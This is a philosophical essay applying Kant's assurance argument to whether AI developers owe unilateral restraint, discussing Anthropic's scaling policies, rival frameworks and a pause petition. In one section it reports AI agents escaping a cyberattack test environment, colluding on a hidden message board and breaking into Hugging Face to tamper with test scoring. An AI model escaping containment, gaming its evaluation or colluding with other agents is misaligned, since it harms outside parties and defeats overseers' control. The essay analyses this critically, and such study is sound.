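Slenzok and Trzcionka argue that if Anna's claim does bind Bruno, as Kant's defenders could say, then it is already a conclusive right, and she did not need the state to give it to her. They also reject Martin Stone and Rafeeq Hasan's suggestion that anyone who claims land demands respect for her claim and so commits herself to a system that respects everyone's claims. Slenzok and Trzcionka reply that if this commitment created an enforceable duty to join a state, somebody would have to hold an enforceable right to her joining. Since an act of appropriation would have created that right, it would be the conclusive property right that Stone and Hasan say cannot exist before the state.

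Slenzok and Trzcionka accept that innate right exists in the state of nature and could in principle ground a duty to leave it, but they argue that it instead supports a prima facie duty to stay. A state collects taxes without each person's consent, forbids anyone else to offer protection or judgment in its territory, and claims the final decision about everyone's property. Kant himself calls the sovereign the supreme proprietor of the land. Slenzok and Trzcionka also cite the philosopher Billy Christmas, who argues that founding a state is as one-sided an act as fencing a field. They conclude that if the objection to the state of nature is that some people impose their will on others, the state makes that problem worse. They do not claim to have proved that a stateless society would do better, which they regard as partly an empirical question.

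Capps and Rivers derive the duty without relying on provisional ownership. Others might choose to occupy even the place where a person stands, so people restrict one another's freedom before anyone claims a field. They argue that this makes the state of nature wrongful, even for someone who does nothing. Vujeva (2026), in *Freedom, property rights and the state*, also begins with the innate right to freedom but keeps property in the argument. Innate right indirectly requires that people be able to own things, and they can own them conclusively only in a lawful condition, so they have a duty to enter one. On this account, Anna has this duty even if she does not yet own anything.

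This meets the first objection, because the duty now rests on a right that the sceptics themselves accept. It also fits section 8, where Kant, who has not yet introduced provisional ownership, concludes that people can own external things only in a lawful condition. But anyone who gives this answer has to read his concession in section 44 narrowly or set it aside. Capps and Rivers also claim too much for mere presence. Kant says in section 13 that people have a right to be wherever nature or chance has placed them, so Anna can hardly wrong Bruno just by standing somewhere. The argument is more convincing once they move about and disagree. If they collide on a narrow path and each sincerely believes that the other pushed first, they need a judge even though neither has claimed any property.

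The objection to the state is harder to answer. Capps and Rivers can say that a public official decides under a law that binds everyone, including the official, which no private person can do. This explains how a state could differ from a powerful neighbour, but does not show that any existing state does. The sceptics also suggest that private courts might settle disputes well enough by applying natural law or shared conventions. If they are right, people may not need a state. But if rules always leave room for good-faith disagreement, as Ripstein argues, some body must have authority to decide for everyone, and Kant's conclusion follows. The sceptics are still defending a lawful society without a state, with courts and some kind of enforcement, so their argument does not support someone who wants to remain free of common rules.

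### What one party owes before there is law

A party that cannot create public law alone can still be willing to be bound by it, take real steps toward common rules, and refrain from obstructing others who try to establish them. Of these three, Kant comes closest to stating the first. He condemns the will to remain in the state of nature, and in section 9 he gives the better standing to a possessor who is ready for a lawful condition.

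We must partly infer what counts as being willing. Right concerns outward conduct, so privately feeling ready cannot be enough. Anna would have to show her willingness, for instance by offering to take the dispute over the strip to a common judge, or by accepting if Bruno offered first. She would also have to accept that she might lose. If she agreed only to a judge who was certain to rule for her, she would still be insisting on her own will.

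Kant's text also supports the general requirement to take steps, because the postulate requires people to leave the state of nature, not just be ready to leave. He does not say which steps a single person must take or how much she must sacrifice for them. The claim that Anna must do what remains open to her is an inference, though a reasonable one if Pinheiro Walla is right that the duty survives each obstacle. Anna might draft a rule for boundaries, offer to pay her share of a constable's wages, or try again after Bruno has refused. She has some latitude about timing and method, but she cannot keep citing Bruno's refusal after she has stopped asking him.

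The requirement not to obstruct is also an inference, probably the safest of them. If the other farmers call a meeting to choose a judge and Bruno pays them to stay at home, he is acting to keep the state of nature in place, which is what Kant's charge of formal wrong describes. Some acts would obstruct a lawful condition even if nobody had yet proposed one. *Toward Perpetual Peace* forbids states at war from breaking the terms of a surrender, among other acts, because such acts would make trust in a later peace impossible. By similar reasoning, Anna must not burn the old boundary records that a future judge would need, even if she has no duty to Bruno to leave his apples alone.

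## The case that developers owe lawmaking instead of lone restraint

If AI developers relate to one another roughly as Anna and Bruno do, a developer whose rivals will not hold back owes them an effort to create rules that would bind every developer, but does not owe it to them to hold back alone. The argument combines claims from the Doctrine of Right with claims about the AI industry.

1. Beyond respecting innate rights, a party owes others forbearance as a duty of right only if it has assurance that they will observe the same limits (Kant, sections 8 and 42).
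2. Only a public authority over all the parties can provide this assurance (Kant, section 8).
3. No public authority can hold every frontier developer, meaning every company that builds the most capable models, to a common limit (a claim about AI).
4. Therefore no frontier developer owes its rivals unilateral restraint.
5. Parties who cannot avoid affecting one another must enter a lawful condition together (Kant, section 42).
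6. Frontier developers cannot avoid affecting one another (a claim about AI).
7. Therefore each frontier developer owes the others a genuine effort to establish common rules that bind them all.

The claim that no authority covers every developer is most plausible across borders. Congress could bind every American company without binding a Chinese one. Under Kant's wording in section 8, Anna needs assurance from everyone else, not just from most people or her nearest neighbour, so a single gap in coverage is enough to leave her without it.

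The argument also treats a developer's restraint as a kind of forbearance, which is less obvious. When Anna stays out of the orchard, she leaves alone something that Bruno claims. A developer that pauses training gives up an opportunity of its own, and no rival has a claim to that. A rival could have a claim only under a shared limit, such as a legal cap on training runs. Each company that kept to the cap could then demand that the others do the same, but that right would come from the law, so no company has it yet. On this reading, the conclusion about rivals is secure but hardly needs Kant, since few people think that Anthropic wrongs OpenAI by training a better model. Kant contributes more to the second conclusion, that developers who cite the lack of common rules must try to establish some.

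That conclusion depends on whether developers can avoid one another. Anna could get out of Bruno's reach by moving to an empty valley. A company could stop building frontier models, even if it would lose a lot by stopping, but it and everyone else would still live with whatever the remaining developers built. If this is what makes common rules necessary, the public and its governments also have a duty to seek them, and developers differ mainly in how much they can do to bring those rules about.

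### How Anthropic changed its pledge

Anthropic has come closest to making this argument as company policy, though without citing Kant. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. If a model reached a certain level of capability, for example in helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. This commitment did not depend on whether rivals did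 the same.

Anthropic (2026) explained in February why it was replacing this policy. It had hoped that other companies would copy the framework, that reaching a capability threshold would produce evidence to persuade governments, and that governments would be coordinating by the time the necessary safeguards were too hard for one company to implement alone. Some of this happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and in May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards at what it considered a reasonable cost. But the thresholds were ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Meanwhile, the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth.

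Anthropic also worried that it might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the intended spirit of the policy. The worry about feasibility differs from a worry about rivals, because a company that cannot protect a model from a state's best hackers can still decline to train it. To explain why it should not have to decline, Anthropic needed an argument about what other developers would do.

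Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, described a "collective action problem" in which the overall risk depends on many developers. If one paused to add safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

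The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. The two differ little for models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, because the company expects to meet the recommended standard anyway. They differ more for models that could automate the work of leading research teams. For these models, Anthropic recommends that every developer show that even attackers backed by powerful states could not use or steal the model to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Its own plan consists of ambitious security research, central records of its development work, tests of its models' behaviour and safeguards, and published reports on risk, but offers no guarantee that AI this advanced would be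 safe.

Anthropic's reasoning closely resembles Kant's in two ways. Anthropic observes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and concludes that third parties should probably decide which safety arguments are adequate. Anna and Bruno need a judge for the same reason. Anthropic also holds that the security a developer needs depends on which attackers are not bound by a credible safety regime. Developers within such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their models. This is close to Kant's maxim that everyone is presumed bad until he has provided security.

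### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic made some of its restraint mandatory by adding competitor-contingent commitments, which are promises to meet a safety standard if relevant rivals are in a certain position. They appear in Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still the latest version when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. Two of the three apply only to "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress.

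| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction as far as it can tell, and to delay as needed until it does |
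| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The table leaves out the case in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. Since the promise to match competitors requires strong evidence about every relevant one, a single careless competitor releases Anthropic from it. This is probably both the most dangerous case and the one the company had in mind when it described the collective action problem. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. In April it revised the policy to make clear that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, but this does not commit it to pausing.

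By Kant's argument, Anthropic promises its rivals more than it owes them. Evidence that competitors are careful today is not assurance in his sense, and neither are Bruno's thirty years of turning up for the harvest. Anthropic would match careful competitors even though no court could compel them to stay careful. Its promise to delay while it is far ahead is even less reciprocal, because its rivals would have given nothing in return. That promise makes sense if restraint is meant to reduce risk and the company can delay without being overtaken.

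The policy has another provision that fits the second half of Kant's argument better. Suppose Anthropic concludes that the industry is imposing a high risk, but justifies going ahead partly because other developers' systems would impose much of that risk anyway. It must then publish an analysis of its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and report what it did to raise public awareness and encourage appropriate regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must both approve the report. In effect, if Anthropic uses the excuse that rivals will not stop, it must account for its efforts to promote lawmaking. The provision doesn't specify how much effort is enough, and no outside body can reject the account.

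OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also made their safeguards depend on what competitors do. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release, publicly acknowledge that it is lowering its requirements, and judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind stated in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole industry uses them, and that its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

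OpenAI's clause lets the company do less when a competitor behaves badly, while two of Anthropic's clauses require it to do more when competitors behave well. The practical effect may be much the same, since both companies would have weaker commitments when a careless competitor catches up. OpenAI's clause at least sets a minimum, but one that is relative to the careless developer. If several companies adopted the same clause, each could lower its standard to just above that of the least careful company, as long as it judged that the overall risk would not rise much.

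### Two requests for a way to slow down

By the summer of 2026, people at the leading companies were asking for a way to slow down together. On 4 June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Favaro and Clark reported that Claude, Anthropic's model, had written more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its codebase in May. They thought full recursive self-improvement was not inevitable but could arrive before most institutions were ready for it.

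The essay said that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development. The company expected to do so if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. Such a pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions. Someone would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who adjudicates. The essay promised research by the Anthropic Institute towards such a system, and invited policymakers, other researchers, civil society and other AI companies to discuss it.

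Favaro and Clark accepted that a pause by one laboratory is "achievable immediately" but thought it would accomplish much less, because it would change which company leads without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. This claim is milder than the one in the Responsible Scaling Policy, since a pause that accomplishes less may still be worth making, while one that leaves the world less safe is not.

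The employees' statement "Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort and asked for governance tools as well as technical ones. Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, told her that they wanted the option of a pause later, with support from a third party, rather than a pause now. Experts told her that the laboratories wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that would apply the same rules to every company at the same time. That is close to what Kant means by an omnilateral will, at least within one country.

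SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, all employees of companies building frontier models. A copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta; 267 of all signatories are anonymous. The signatories also include John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, and Mark Chen, chief research officer of OpenAI. Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the statement in his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), which reported that the total had passed 1,300 by 4 August.

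The signatures are evidence that many people in the industry want common rules, or at least the means to make them. Employees signed as individuals, so the signatures do not commit their companies to anything, and almost half of the first-day signatories worked for Anthropic. The signatories also asked for tools, and a government could develop the tools for a slowdown without ever requiring one by law. In Kant's terms, signing is a step towards a lawful condition and perhaps shows willingness to live under one, but the signatories still have to accept actual rules when someone proposes them. Amodei went further in November by outlining legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

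### A precedent in environmental ethics

The philosopher Baylor Johnson defended a conclusion of the same form in *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons* (2003). In a tragedy of the commons, many people share a resource that can support only limited use. Each herder on a shared pasture gains by adding another cow, but all of them share the damage, and together they ruin the grass. Johnson argues that each herder's duty is to work for a collective agreement that limits everyone. In his view, she has no duty to keep only as many cows as the pasture could support if everyone did the same, because her restraint alone cannot be expected to save the pasture while the others remain free to use the grass she leaves.

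Baylor Johnson's view matches the conclusion that developers owe lawmaking instead of lone restraint, but his reason differs from Kant's. Johnson thinks lone restraint would be futile, while Kant thinks an obligation to hold back alone would be one-sided. If a single herder could save the pasture by keeping fewer cows, Johnson's argument would no longer excuse her, but the herders would still be unequal in the way that concerns Kant. Anthropic's collective action problem is much closer to Johnson's argument than to Kant's.

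The comparison with a pasture is also imperfect. One herder among hundreds makes almost no difference, but only a handful of companies are at the frontier, so a pause by one could matter more. A single badly aligned model could also do great damage even if every other developer were careful, whereas one more cow is harmless if the other herders keep few. The futility of lone restraint is therefore a good reason to keep contributing a trivial share of a shared harm, but a weaker reason to release a model that is dangerous by itself.

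In *Climate, Collective Action and Individual Ethical Obligations* (2010), Marion Hourdequin replies to Baylor Johnson that people should reduce their own greenhouse gas emissions as well as work for a collective solution. She gives two reasons. The first is moral integrity, which requires a person's private conduct to fit her political positions. The second draws on a Confucian view of people as formed by their relationships. Because people influence one another, treating each person as an isolated chooser whose example changes nothing misrepresents the problem.

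Her second reason has some support from Anthropic's history. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks soon after Anthropic published its first one. Amodei also says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is his account of his own company's influence, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that restraint by one developer achieves nothing. Both could be true if companies copy practices that are easy to adopt but not those that would lose them their lead. Anthropic's promise to match a competitor's better safeguard, which applies only if the cost is similar or lower, suggests that the company sees it this way. No leading developer seems to have tried a long pause, so it is unknown whether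 one would persuade anyone.

Hourdequin's argument from integrity is a more direct challenge to a company that asks for limits while it races. The company could reply that it is not a hypocrite, because it openly describes its conduct as conditional. That seems partly fair, since a person can vote for higher taxes without sending the government extra money. But the reply works only for burdens that make no sense unless others share them. It doesn't excuse a company for skipping a test that it tells legislators is essential and could run within a week. Amodei's decision to admit outside evaluators before any law required it shows the kind of consistency that Hourdequin's argument calls for. Her argument does not settle how large a sacrifice integrity can require.

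### Reciprocity and total risk

Anthropic and Kant may both conclude that a developer need not stop alone, but their arguments lead to different conclusions in several cases. For example, a developer two years ahead of rivals who refuse every limit could pause for six months without being overtaken, and the total risk would probably fall. An argument from total risk then favours pausing, which is why Anthropic promises to delay when it has a clear lead. On Kant's argument, the size of the lead is irrelevant, and the developer still owes its rivals nothing.

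Suppose an enforceable treaty limits every developer, and one company believes that breaking the limit would make the world safer because its new model could defend against cyberattacks. Kant would require the company to obey, but it would have a reason to cheat if only total risk mattered. A developer that wants common rules therefore needs more than the total-risk argument, or it will have to consider breaking the rules whenever it predicts that doing so would reduce total risk.

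The arguments also differ in how far they discourage restraint. Kant's argument releases Anna from an obligation but leaves her free to be generous. If Anthropic is right that a lone pause could make the world less safe, a careful developer has a reason to continue. This stronger conclusion needs much more evidence, because it depends on predictions that rivals would take the developer's place, that the developer would lose its influence, and that its influence does more good than its models do harm. Amodei accepts that Anthropic also speeds up the field when it is ahead.

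The developer that makes these predictions is also judging its own case. Any company can regard itself as the responsible one whose absence would make matters worse, and if several do, they all carry on. Kant makes this complaint about the state of nature in section 44. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised a similar concern in September. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic draws others into a race for capability as well as a race for safety, and that this isn't worthwhile if even the safest company's standards are inadequate.

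Neither critic has shown that a lone pause would reduce risk. Their objections concern who may decide, and so support the second half of the Kantian argument. If each developer makes forecasts that favour itself, they need a body that can judge between them. An agreement among the leading companies would not be enough because it could not bind other developers, just as a bargain between Anna and Bruno could not bind a third farmer.

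Leading developers have briefly held back on their own. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Sam Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, Axios reported. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei might extend the six-week delay if he was not satisfied with the company's progress by January (Derek Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Pausing a release is a smaller sacrifice than stopping research, and six weeks is short, so these cases do not refute the worry about a long pause. They do show that "we cannot stop alone" is too broad. A developer that cites its rivals' conduct as a reason not to stop has to specify which measure it cannot take alone, and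 for how long.

### From "not owed to rivals" to "permitted"

Even if the argument succeeds completely, it shows only that rivals have no right to a developer's unilateral restraint. The developer may still owe restraint to people outside the race, whatever its rivals do. Anna has no duty to Bruno to leave his apples alone, but she may not set fire to the orchard while his children are in it. The developer may also have duties of virtue that nobody can enforce.

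The duty to establish common rules itself requires some restraint. If Anna must not burn the boundary records that a future judge would need, a developer must not take steps that would leave future lawmakers with nothing they could control. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model, the numbers needed to run it, might be such a step, because no later law could recall every copy. Another might be handing AI research to systems that improve faster than people can understand them. Amodei warned in September that recursive self-improvement could outrun our ability to understand and control AI, and that developers should pursue it very carefully, if at all. If that is right, a developer cannot excuse pursuing it without restraint by saying that it would prefer common rules. Doing so could destroy the conditions for making those rules, even if a rival were willing to do the same.

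## The case that restraint is still owed to people outside the race

When a rival drops its safeguards, a developer can lose only the duties that depended on the rival's conduct. For Kant, duties about property and contracts depend on assurance, but duties about people's bodies do not. If an AI system killed people who had no part in the competition, its developer could not justify the deaths to their families by pointing out that another company had been just as careless.

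### Why a bystander does not have to offer assurance

Kant wrote little about the body. Hasan (2023), in *The Body in Kant's Doctrine of Right*, finds this surprising, because Kant thinks rights exist to secure freedom from other people's wills, and rights over one's body matter more to that freedom than property rights do. Interpreters therefore have to infer the limit on the assurance argument largely from how Kant worded his remarks on property.

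Section 8 concerns external objects, which excludes bodies. Section 42 is less explicit. In the translation Hodgson (2010) uses in *Kant on Property Rights and the State*, nobody has to refrain from "encroaching on what another possesses" unless the other gives equal assurance. The reason for this condition doesn't apply to bodies, because a person who merely has a body, unlike Anna with her field, has not put anyone under a new obligation. This is so even if one could argue that people possess their bodies too, especially since Kant calls innate right the "internal mine and thine".

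Bystanders also attack nobody. Kant lets people use force against a wrongful attacker, and even strike first to prevent the attack, but he denies that anyone has a "right of necessity" against a person who has used no violence. His example is a shipwrecked man who saves himself by pushing someone else off a plank. The man does wrong, though no criminal law could sensibly punish him, because the threat of execution later cannot outweigh the fear of drowning now. A developer that says it must drop its safeguards or go out of business is also pleading necessity. But it stands to lose a business, not a life, and a large enough fine might well deter it, so it could not even claim the shipwrecked man's exemption from punishment.

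A bystander's harmlessness would not by itself protect her property. Under section 8, Anna has to respect others' property only if everyone assures her that they will respect hers, and one harmless neighbour cannot give that assurance on everyone's behalf. The bystander's body is protected because her right to it is innate and so does not depend on assurance. Her harmlessness only prevents the developer from claiming self-defence.

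### Two tunnels under one house

Suppose a seam of silver runs beneath Clara's house, in a district with no public law. Two firms, Northern and Southern, are tunnelling towards the silver, and whichever reaches it first will take it. Each firm spends a third of the working day propping up its tunnel with timber, because otherwise the ground may give way. Southern stops using timber. Northern's director calculates that his firm will lose unless it stops too.

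Northern owes Southern very little. Neither firm owns the silver, so Northern does not have to slow down to give Southern a fair chance. If the two had agreed on a common speed, neither could enforce the agreement. But each firm owes the other's miners bodily safety. Southern's recklessness does not cancel this duty, since Hodgson points out that even a wrongdoer keeps the right to freedom, although others may use some otherwise forbidden kinds of force against him. Northern may not win the race by bringing down Southern's tunnel while people are inside.

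Northern owes Clara a tunnel that will not collapse under her. Nobody would doubt this if Northern had no competitor, and Southern's decision does not change what Northern owes her. Northern can complain that Southern has gained an unfair advantage, but Clara did not gain it. The duty is also mutual, unlike the one-sided restraint that troubled Kant in the case of Anna and Bruno. Clara owes Northern's miners the same care for their bodies, and she has done nothing to endanger them.

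Southern's recklessness may even increase what Northern has to do. If Southern's unsupported tunnel has weakened the ground, the timber that was enough last month may not be enough now. Northern must then use more or stop digging, even though it didn't cause the damage.

Southern could reduce Northern's duty in one way. If Southern's tunnel has already brought the house down and Clara has moved away, timber under the ruins no longer protects her. But while she still lives there, Northern cannot excuse itself by arguing that Southern will probably kill her anyway, just as someone who poisons a person's tea is not excused because someone else independently poisoned it too.

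Clara's house complicates the example because it is property. By the assurance argument, her claim to it would be only provisional in a district without public law. If she were away for the winter, she might have no right to require Northern to keep the building standing. Her strongest claim concerns her own body, and it extends to the house only while she is inside.

### From timber to AI safeguards

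In AI development, the silver corresponds to a lead over competitors, the timber to safeguards, and Clara to anyone a dangerous system could injure. A developer has no duty to help a rival keep its place in the market. But if the developer has promised to test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, the people who might die are just as entitled to protection if a rival skips such tests.

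In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, participants generally regarded the public as most vulnerable, but for most risks they assigned primary responsibility to AI developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The study compares this with aviation and medicines, where passengers and patients are exposed but engineers, manufacturers and regulators must prevent the harm. It also describes a moral hazard, in which companies under competitive pressure have less reason to take precautions because other people bear much of the harm when something goes wrong. The experts' judgement counts against treating the public as just another competitor that must look after itself, though it does not establish a duty of right.

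Unlike the harm from the tunnels, much of the harm from AI would depend on somebody else's choice. If a terrorist uses a model to design a weapon and kills people with it, the terrorist is the murderer. Kant's concept of right covers the influence that people have on each other "immediately or mediately", so the developer's contribution may still fall under it. But this does not settle how far a supplier is responsible for what its customers do. The argument is strongest where the developer's own agents cause the injury, or where the developer knowingly supplies a capability that people would otherwise find very hard to obtain.

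The public also includes people who want the benefits of AI. Many of them use it, own shares in the companies or hope it will cure their illnesses. Those who accept the risk for themselves have less reason to complain, but they cannot accept it on behalf of their neighbours.

### Withdrawal and duties of virtue

Northern might be unable to afford the timber and stay in the race. Kant's second precept, to wrong nobody even if that means withdrawing from others, then requires it to stop digging. The precept makes no exception for a firm whose competitors are still at work. Likewise, a developer that cannot make a system safe enough for the people it would endanger must leave it unbuilt or unreleased, and the developer is not wronged by losing its position.

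This duty demands more than installing whatever safeguards are affordable. It can require a developer to pause, if nothing else would keep it from endangering people. But a developer that withdraws fulfils only its own duty. Clara may still die in Southern's tunnel, and Northern's withdrawal gives her no remedy against Southern.

The assurance argument does not affect duties of virtue, which would still give reasons for restraint even if the whole argument from innate right failed. If Clara is away and Northern has no duty of right to save her empty house, its director still has a strong moral reason not to destroy it for the sake of a few weeks' digging. The people who run AI companies may have similar reasons to avoid ruining livelihoods or to help hospitals defend themselves against new kinds of cyberattack.

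Competition can affect duties of virtue more than it affects duties of right. Kant thinks ethics leaves some latitude that strict right does not, and a company close to bankruptcy can give less help than a rich one. Virtue is therefore a poor substitute for innate right when lives are at stake.

### What happened to Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents injured companies that were not competing with it to build the most capable model. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks on a set of problems called ExploitGym. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that it had deliberately left its deployment safeguards off for this test. The agents broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face to cheat on the test.

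OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research investigate on its premises for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared on 26 August. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The most common reason the agents gave for joining was to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick or tamper with the scoring.

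Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models. The company had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and as a precaution it advised users to replace their access tokens. When it published this account on 16 July, it did not know whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the compromise to 11–13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July and informed Hugging Face the next day. According to Fortune (2026), another company, Modal Labs, also reported access by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI said the agents had used accounts on four other services during the incident.

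The break-in shows that a developer can injure outsiders before it releases anything, so its duties to them must cover internal tests as well as products. The evidence does not show that competition caused the break-in. In its statement, OpenAI did not blame a rival for the missing safeguards, and the outside investigators had no mandate to assess how effective the safeguards were.

The injury was to data, computers and credentials, which belong to companies by acquired right. In a true state of nature, innate right would not have protected Hugging Face's servers, though it would have protected patients if the agents had broken into a hospital and disabled its equipment. A developer cannot count on escaped agents to choose a target where nobody gets hurt. It therefore owes containment to the people they might injure, and this containment also protects companies such as Hugging Face.

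### Who decides how much risk is a wrong?

Clara and Northern may agree that the tunnel needs timber but disagree about how much. Suppose a beam every metre leaves a one-in-a-million chance of collapse, while a beam every three metres leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance. Kant's definition of innate right includes no threshold for acceptable risk, so it can't settle their disagreement.

A right against all risk would be unworkable. Ordinary actions constantly endanger others, as Steigleder (2012) points out in *Risk and Rights*, so such a right would drastically restrict everyone's freedom. Drawing on Kant and Alan Gewirth, he proposes two principles. People have a right not to be put at risk of relevant harm by others without sufficient reason, and a right, within limits, to act in ways that put others at risk. He distinguishes risks that people must generally be free to impose, because a ban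 would restrict freedom too much, from risks that need a specific justification, because a general permission would leave those affected too exposed. His account also covers dangers whose probability nobody can calculate, as is usual with advanced AI.

Driving to work is probably a risk that people may generally impose, while a training run that might produce an uncontrollable system surely needs a specific justification. But Northern and Clara can each apply the standard of "sufficient reason" in good faith and reach different answers.

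Philosophers also disagree about why a risk would wrong someone if no harm follows. Steigleder discusses Stephen Perry's argument about factory workers who breathe a toxin that makes a quarter of them ill. In a deterministic world, each worker either has the characteristics that lead to illness or does not, so the risk is not a harm in addition to the illness. Perry still thinks that imposing the risk can infringe people's rights. A Jotwell review of John Oberdiek's *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012) explains that if imposing a risk is wrong in itself, it must be wrong even when the injury never happens. The disagreement affects whether the public has a complaint after a near miss, but it matters less to a developer deciding on safeguards, who cannot know in advance whether anyone will be injured.

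The limits of bodily rights can be unclear even without uncertainty about the future. In *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, Ripstein imagines someone whose shout startles a person at the edge of a cliff. He has not touched her, and measuring the force of the sound would not settle whether he has wronged her. In another case, two people each believe the other is attacking, and both use force in self-defence. A court could find that only one of them was the aggressor, but in the state of nature neither has to defer to the other's judgement. Japa Pallikkathayil, in *Deriving Morality from Politics* (2010), likewise argues that political institutions are needed to settle what people's rights over their bodies require.

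Innate right has another weakness in the state of nature. People may defend their bodies during an attack, but Hodgson notes that nobody has the authority to punish the attacker afterwards. Ripstein adds that the victim cannot claim damages either, because nobody yet has conclusive title to the money or goods that would be paid. This makes prevention more important, since the timber is Clara's only protection if she cannot recover anything after the tunnel collapses.

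Hanisch (2018), in *The Mirage of Kantian Human Rights*, goes much further than either of them. He argues that before public law, even innate right is only a conditional claim about the rights people would have if they lived under law. If he is right, Clara has no actual right against Northern yet, and the case for restraint has to rely on virtue and the duty to create public law. But his reading is hard to reconcile with Kant's definition of innate right, and he would have to explain what entitles a person in the state of nature to push away an attacker.

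The indeterminacy objection is more modest and harder to dismiss, but it does not let the developer choose its own standard. Ripstein argues that equal freedom requires an objective standard of care, such as the care an ordinary reasonable person would take. If Northern only had to do its sincere best, Clara's safety would depend on its engineers' skill and its director's optimism. Without a court, nobody can fix the exact standard for both of them, so they can argue about how far apart the beams should be. But a firm that uses no timber because its competitor uses none is clearly not applying any standard of care.

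For the cases in between, a developer that cannot rightfully decide alone has a reason to let someone else decide, and therefore a duty to seek common rules for the public's sake as well as its rivals'. An expert panel chosen by the industry would have knowledge but might lack authority over the people at risk. The Blog of the APA's *Democratic Law in the State of Nature* (2026) suggests that, on one interpretation of Kant, rights "either are democratic, or they are not rights at all". If so, the people in the house must have a share in making the rule about timber. States may also have a duty to make such rules. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases a duty to regulate AI on the right to life in human rights treaties, while acknowledging that AI may also help protect human rights, for example by mitigating disease outbreaks.

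### Endangering people for their own good

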